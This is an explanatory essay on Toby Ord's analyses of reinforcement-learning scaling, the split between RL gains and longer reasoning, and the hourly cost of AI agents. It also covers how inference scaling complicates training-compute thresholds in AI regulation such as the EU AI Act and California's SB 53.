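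Epoch AI had made a milder forecast. It expected RL compute to grow tenfold every few months until it reached the scale of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. Growth would then slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole.

### Information per unit of compute

Ord explains the poor returns in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pre-training, a model gets about three bits of information from each token, because its prediction is immediately compared with the correct token. In RL, it may have to generate more than 10,000 tokens before its answer is marked right or wrong, and that mark provides at most one bit.

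However, a constant disadvantage of this kind cannot explain the o1 chart. In the comments on *How well does RL scale?*, the forum version of Ord's essay, a reader Ord calls Jacob pointed out that if RL always needed 10,000 times the compute, its line would move to the right but keep the same slope. Ord agreed and suggested a partial explanation. As DeepSeek trained R1, its answers grew longer roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, the longer answers halve the slope.

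Ord warned that the argument rests on a couple of large assumptions. Jacob accepted the calculation but noted that developers could control the length of answers. He also expected better training data to improve RL's slope. He guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pre-training, whereas Ord's figures imply 3 times as many. By Jacob's estimate, a GPT-sized step would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL, instead of a million times more.

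### Separating RL from longer reasoning

RL also teaches models to write much longer chains of thought, which add to the cost of every use. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to measure how much of the improvement depends on these longer chains. He compared a reasoning model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, with its presumed base model, the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5.

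Ord used Epoch AI's test data to plot each model's score against the number of tokens it wrote. He drew a line through the results for Sonnet 3.7 at different reasoning lengths and measured how far Sonnet 3.5 fell below it. That gap is what RL adds when both models write the same amount. The rest of the improvement comes from writing longer answers, up to about 30 times as long on the mathematics test MATH.

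| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice olympiad qualifier) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The 92 per cent figure is partly an artefact of drawing a straight line near zero, where scores have to level off. Ord tried S-curves instead and still found that longer reasoning contributed substantially more than RL did at equal reasoning length.

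Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* had earlier used the same pair of models and found a roughly even split. Anson Ho and Arden Berg compared Sonnet 3.5 with Sonnet 3.7, first with Sonnet 3.7's extended thinking off and then with it on. They attributed the improvement in the first comparison to training. But even with thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.5, so some of that improvement came from longer answers. Ord's method corrects for this. The two results also use different units, since Ho and Berg converted scores into the extra pre-training compute that would have produced them. Both analyses depend on the guess that Sonnet 3.7 is Sonnet 3.5 with reasoning training added. If Anthropic made other improvements too, Ord's figures overstate what RL adds at equal length.

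Any such split has a deeper problem, because RL is what makes the long reasoning useful. Suppose Sonnet 3.5 would have gained only 5 points on MATH from answers 30 times as long (an invented figure). Someone who counted the longer answers first and the RL second would credit 5 points to inference and 29 to RL. Ord counts the RL first, and so credits 28 points to inference and 6 to RL. Both orders are valid and give the same total of 34.

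Ord's order suits a question about running costs because it shows a buyer how much of the improvement would disappear with short answers. It doesn't show what a developer would lose by skipping RL. A commenter on *How well does RL scale?* raised this point by asking whether the purely pre-trained version of Grok 4 could match the finished model if it had 100 times the inference. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning productive. He maintained that most of RL's benefit comes from this longer reasoning, so developers who pay for RL must also pay for the inference to get it.

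Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes two kinds of model. Some benefit from extra compute only up to the most they used per task in training, while some newer ones keep improving well beyond that. To sell longer reasoning with the older kind, a developer has to train at that length, so the costs of RL and inference rise together. The newer kind can use more inference without more RL, so it makes more sense to count the two costs separately.

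### How far the slopes can be trusted

In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI agreed that RL's gains come largely with longer outputs, but advised taking the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt". The figure comes from a few points on axes without numbers, and OpenAI has released RL training curves only for AIME. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the cost. Better methods and more varied training problems have probably steepened the curve since.

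Khatri and colleagues provide the best public evidence on how much methods matter. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training models on mathematics problems, and fitted the results with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where R is the share of problems solved after C units of RL compute, R₀ the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute needed for half the total gain, and B the steepness of the climb. In their largest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the next 50,000. Training recipes differed in both steepness and ceiling. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Epoch AI notes that their combined recipe, ScaleRL, climbs more than twice as steeply as the widely used method GRPO, although at far smaller scale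 than o1 or o3.

The formula differs sharply from Ord's slope. With B at about 2, as in some of the ScaleRL runs, going from 20 to 80 per cent of the available gain takes only four times the compute. But the score levels off at about 61 per cent on problems like those in training, and extra RL then adds almost nothing. To go higher, the researchers had to change something else. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. Raising the limit on output length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed progress at first but led to a higher final score. Both changes make the model more expensive to run, which supports Ord's view that RL's benefits bring higher inference costs.

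Later studies give more reason to doubt a slope taken from one chart. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) explains that the local slope of such a curve is small near its start and its ceiling and largest in between, so the measured slope depends on which part a developer plots. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size grows with the RL budget, so a curve for a single model may understate what a larger budget could achieve. It also reports that there were few earlier studies to build on.

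These curves have been reliable only a short way beyond the data used to fit them. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), forecasts for mathematics held up well to about twice the compute used for the fit, and forecasts for coding and planning were less dependable. Ord's 10,000-fold figure matches the range of OpenAI's o3 chart, but his million-fold figure goes well beyond anything researchers have tested in public.

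### RL since October 2025

The first part of Ord's forecast, that RL would stop being cheap, looks right. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warned that complete, frontier-level post-training is rapidly moving out of reach because of the resources it needs, much as pre-training had by early 2023. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed using more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the base model. If so, another tenfold increase in RL compute would multiply total training compute by more than 5.5.

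Developers have still kept finding gains. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, credited growing RL compute with the major advances of the preceding months. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) described further RL on Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that had already undergone extensive RL for coding. Its score rose from 44.2 to 50.0 per cent on Cognition's own FrontierCode benchmark and from 68.5 to 73.0 per cent on DeepSWE. Further RL clearly still helped, but the scores alone don't show how much compute each point required, which is what Ord's argument is about.

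Broader measures show faster progress since RL took off. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its capabilities index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, though that doesn't show how much of it RL caused. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four measures, which were concentrated in mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check answers. The fourth, based on a test that allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. This pattern fits Ord's hypothesis that RL gives models great depth in the skills developers train for and less of the breadth that came with pre-training.

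### What Ord infers for timelines

Ord concludes that growth in compute will drive AI progress less than many people expect, unless someone finds a new way to scale or makes RL much more efficient. He went further in *How well does RL scale?*, suggesting that the field may have lost the ability to "effectively turn more compute into more intelligence". In the comments on the essay, he conceded that this passage came across more strongly than he had intended. He still expected progress to slow, but left open whether self-improving AI might speed it up or a market crash might slow it further.

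Part of Ord's reasoning is that many consumers spend about $1 a day on AI, and few could afford $1,000 a day if a GPT-sized improvement required 1,000 times the inference. His critic in the comments replied that customers would pay more for models that could do longer and more valuable jobs. Ord thought this plausible for some industrial uses, such as coding, but remained sceptical.

Ord's forecast is correspondingly cautious and very wide. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were misaligned with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80 per cent interval ran from 3 to 100 years, and he gave transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. He keeps the range wide mainly because experts continue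 to disagree and many of them are very uncertain themselves. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, he gave the same median and said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

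## The hourly cost of AI agents and the consequences for regulation

These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, but using AI for a task may be too expensive when it first becomes possible. The best-known trend for AI agents, which are systems that work through a task in many steps, doesn't include cost. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. GPT-2 managed software tasks that take a person a few seconds, and by late 2025 the best models managed tasks that take a person a few hours. In December 2025, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asked how much it costs to have AI do those hours of work.

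Over seven years, models had grown about 4,000 times larger and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Better efficiency offset some of the added cost. If time horizons and task costs both triple each year, an agent's hourly cost stays at the same multiple of a human wage. Ord warned that if costs grow faster, the METR trend becomes "the Formula 1 of AI performance", a record of what is possible but not practical.

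### How Ord read METR's cost chart

Ord asked METR how much it had spent on each model, but METR told him the totals would be misleading because it runs a model until its performance stops improving, and sometimes far beyond that point. He instead used a log-log chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which shows spending on a task on the horizontal axis and time horizon on the vertical axis. The human line rises steadily because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' curves rise and then flatten.

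The hourly cost is the spending divided by the horizon. In logarithms,

log(horizon) = log(spending) − log(hourly cost),

so every hourly rate is a straight line with a slope of 1, and cheaper rates lie further to the left. For each model, Ord drew the leftmost such line that touches its curve and called the point of contact the "sweet spot". This is where the model is cheapest per hour of human work. Ord says that diminishing marginal returns begin there, but strictly it is the average return that peaks. The return on each extra dollar starts falling earlier.

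He also marked a "saturation point", where the slope has dropped to a tenth, so spending 10 per cent more lengthens the horizon by only 1 per cent. He admits that a tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

| Worker | Cheapest hourly cost | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | $120 | roughly constant |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | $0.40 | – |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 at the start of its plateau |
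| GPT-5 | – | $13 at 45 minutes, $120 at two hours |
| o3 | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |

On these figures, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, which is 25 times as much for work less than three times as long. o3 costs $525 for a task that an engineer would do for $180, and it fails half the time.

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both the sweet spots and the saturation points. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and inferred that practical uses of agents will lag further and further behind METR's trend.

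Ord also listed several weaknesses in the data. METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from the price of o1, and he suspected the true costs were several times lower. A later METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between those models and the rest. The cost chart covers few models, and some of them give no answer until the last moment, which distorts the ends of their curves. In an online discussion of the essay, Ord said the data were enough to raise the question but not to answer it.

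Another weakness is that Ord plotted cost against horizon rather than release date. Grok 4 came out about three months after o3 and was a hundred times cheaper at its best point, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rise in cost over time.

### The case that agents are cheap

In 2026 a critic responded to Ord by reanalysing METR's data on individual runs, after getting Ord's comments on a draft. The critic estimated the token cost of each task a model had completed and divided it by the cost of human labour for the same task. For tasks close to a model's horizon, the median successful run cost about 3 per cent as much as human labour, and this share did not rise from one model to the next.

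The critic then asked how fast horizons would have grown if companies had refused to pay more than a fixed share of the human cost. This "affordable" horizon is the length of the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing within the limit. It has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months since 2024, both with no limit and with limits of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32 of the human cost. For an engineer paid $120 an hour, 1/32 is $3.75 an hour.

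The two analyses differ mainly because the horizontal axis of METR's chart is a spending limit, and most tasks cost much less than the limit. METR gave each model one large budget, then calculated its horizon at every lower limit by treating unfinished runs as failures. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to successes and failures on tasks of every length. Once the limit covers most of the shorter tasks, raising it lengthens GPT-5's horizon mainly by letting the model finish some tasks of four hours or more. The limit must therefore cover the cost of those long tasks, but Ord divides it by the much shorter horizon to get an hourly cost.

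In the critic's data, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but reached a horizon in that range only with a spending limit of more than $10. If $10 pays for a four-hour task, the real rate is $2.50 an hour, but dividing $10 by a horizon of 1.6 hours gives $6.25. The typical success cost $1.29 for perhaps an hour and a half of work, or about 86 cents an hour. Across models, the critic found that Ord's method overstated the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64. Because the error varies so much between models, it can also create a trend where none exists.

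The 3 per cent figure counts only successes, and among tasks of a given length, a model probably succeeds on the cheaper ones. Someone using a model at its 50 per cent horizon also pays for about one failure per success. If failures cost the same as successes, the true figure is about 6 per cent of human cost, and if they cost ten times as much, it is 33 per cent. When the critic included failures, the median rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed attempts are expensive, but hardly changed for most other models.

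The prices are estimates too. METR's data give only a total token count for each run, so the critic assumed that half the tokens were input and half were output. The critic also used a reseller's prices, which for one Claude model were double Anthropic's. The software METR wraps around each model also differed. These errors could easily shift the 3 per cent figure, but to hide a rising trend they would have to be large and grow with the models' horizons.

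A more serious omission is the cost of checking. For example, a two-hour task might cost $240 with an engineer and about $7 per attempt with an agent. If the engineer needs half an hour to check each attempt, two attempts cost about $134, of which $120 is for checking. Ord himself has suggested that human verification may turn out to be the expense that matters.

Cheap attempts don't make a model economical on tasks much longer than its horizon, either. If its chance of success halves each time a task gets longer by the length of that horizon, it has a one in 32 chance on a task five times as long as its horizon. If each attempt costs 3 per cent of what hiring a person would, repeating the task until the model succeeds costs about as much as hiring the person. Making attempts ten times cheaper moves the break-even point only from about five horizons to a little over eight, so longer horizons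 help much more than lower prices. Ord thinks that success probably declines more slowly than this on long tasks, which would make repeated attempts somewhat more worthwhile.

The rebuttal better reflects what a buyer pays, and Ord's claim that *hourly* costs are rising looks doubtful. His claim about total costs still holds. If horizons double every three months and the agent's share of human cost stays the same, the bill for a task at the horizon grows 16-fold a year because the task contains 16 times as much work.

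It is uncertain how long such comparisons can continue. An hourly cost is only as reliable as the horizon used to calculate it, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities involved in AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Two places to spend inference

The price of running AI also affects who can use it and how governments can oversee it. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), written ten months before his essay on agents, argues that the effects depend on where developers use the extra inference. They can use it at deployment, to give each user a better answer, or during training, to have a model produce long, careful work that its successor is trained on.

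Inference at deployment limits how widely a new model can be used at first. The chips that trained a model can run many copies of it, but if each copy needs 100 times the inference, they can run only 1 per cent as many. Ord also thought that the first systems to match people at a job might cost more than human workers. Researchers could then study these systems, and governments could see them demonstrated, before the systems changed the economy.

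This early warning depends on how much agents cost when they can first do a job. If they cost 3 per cent as much as a human, companies can put them to work immediately. Even a system that started at ten times the human cost would give only about 11 months' notice before its cost fell to the human level, at the 13-fold annual decline given in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026).

Access to AI would become less equal. A dollar a day used to buy everyone much the same assistant, which Ord likens to Andy Warhol's observation that the rich and the poor drink the same Coca-Cola. By early 2025, OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for the version of its models that used the most inference.

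High inference costs would make open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, less useful and less dangerous, because whoever downloads one still has to pay to run it. The same applies to stolen weights. Ord (2025) describes an exception in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London non-profit. Someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon needs good answers to only a few questions and can afford a lot of inference on each. With that much inference, more models would be capable enough to be dangerous.

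Ord's example of using inference during training is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Its network guided a search through possible moves, and the search played better than the network alone. DeepMind trained the network to imitate the results of the search, used the improved network to guide a new search, and repeated the cycle. Within 72 hours, the program won 100 games to zero against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it played at a professional level even without searching.

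Ord was unsure whether the same cycle would work for language models. If it did, the gains would be in the weights, so anyone who downloaded or stole the model would get them without the high running costs. Access might also be more equal, since the finished model would be cheaper to use.

The main harm would be to early warning, because a company could make its best model much more capable without anyone outside knowing. The public would then see a sudden jump when the model was released. Ord therefore wanted companies to disclose their current capabilities and their near-term plans for improving them.

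Companies have since disclosed more, though only in part. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its compute. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competing developers.

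### Training-compute thresholds

Many AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Biden administration's executive order, since rescinded, used 10^26 FLOP. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, uses the same threshold and combines it with a revenue test. Regulators like such thresholds because compute is easy to define and the great majority of models fall far below them.

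Ord's concern is that inference at deployment can make up for training. In February 2025 he suggested a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference.

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP (the exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Its training compute would fall below both thresholds, but it would be as capable as a model well above them. Ord thought that OpenAI's deep research tool, based on o3, might already have outperformed a system pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP. A threshold that counted inference would be hard to apply, because regulators would have to regulate how people use a model as well as the model itself.

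The February essay describes this as "breaking" the strategy of governing by compute, while the October report says it would "complicate" it. Ord now argues that thresholds need not be abandoned. Models with a lot of training compute also benefit from inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. Extra inference also stops helping at some point, although o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model.

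Ord suggested a lower compute threshold for models trained to use large amounts of inference, or tests of what a model can do with a large inference budget. The EU could adopt capability tests under the existing Act, which lets its AI Office designate a model based on its capabilities, but California could not do so under SB 53. Ord also saw a stronger case for regulating companies instead of individual models. He worried about the timing of oversight when inference is used inside training. That compute counts towards the EU threshold, but on his reading oversight starts only when the company puts the model on the EU market.

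Legislators have gone ahead with laws on frontier AI anyway. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

The strongest recent evidence against a 10^26 FLOP threshold comes from a developer, Anthropic. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports similar remarks by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and Kaplan's co-author on the 2020 scaling law. McCandlish said that many recent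 gains in capability came from better algorithms and not just more compute.

Anthropic's statement supports Ord's doubts about thresholds, but for a different reason. Ord expected models below the threshold to catch up through heavy spending on each answer. Anthropic says that better algorithms get more capability from the same training compute, regardless of how much users spend on answers. Ord had played down such improvements in his work on scaling laws because they leave the exponent unchanged, but any fall in the compute needed for a given result can undermine a fixed threshold.

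The figure also includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on LessWrong. So most of these models stayed below 10^26 even when the inference Anthropic used in that training is counted. A commenter in the discussion noted that "most" means the largest Claude models could have used more. A 10^26 threshold may therefore still cover the strongest systems while missing others that were at the frontier when they were released.

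McCandlish said that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that it has proposed 10^25 since June 2026. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes its training is more efficient. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that a draft federal bill written by Anthropic uses the same figure.

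David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this threshold would burden small developers. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Four days later, Anthropic published its figures, which show that a model can be at the frontier with less than a tenth of the compute he estimated. His concern about cost doesn't depend on that estimate, though, because better chips and larger budgets will bring more companies over any fixed threshold.

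Lowering the threshold tenfold would provide some protection against both problems, but not for long. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, as Ord estimated for training, they would offset the change in about two years. By his rule of thumb, a model trained with just under 10^25 would need about 27 times the usual inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^26. On ARC-AGI, o3's high setting used far more than 27 times the usual amount.

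Proposals for international agreements face the same difficulty. One, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public and rely on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to use them. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion concluded that if frontier models need less compute than the plan assumed, secret projects would be easier to run and a pause could not last as long.
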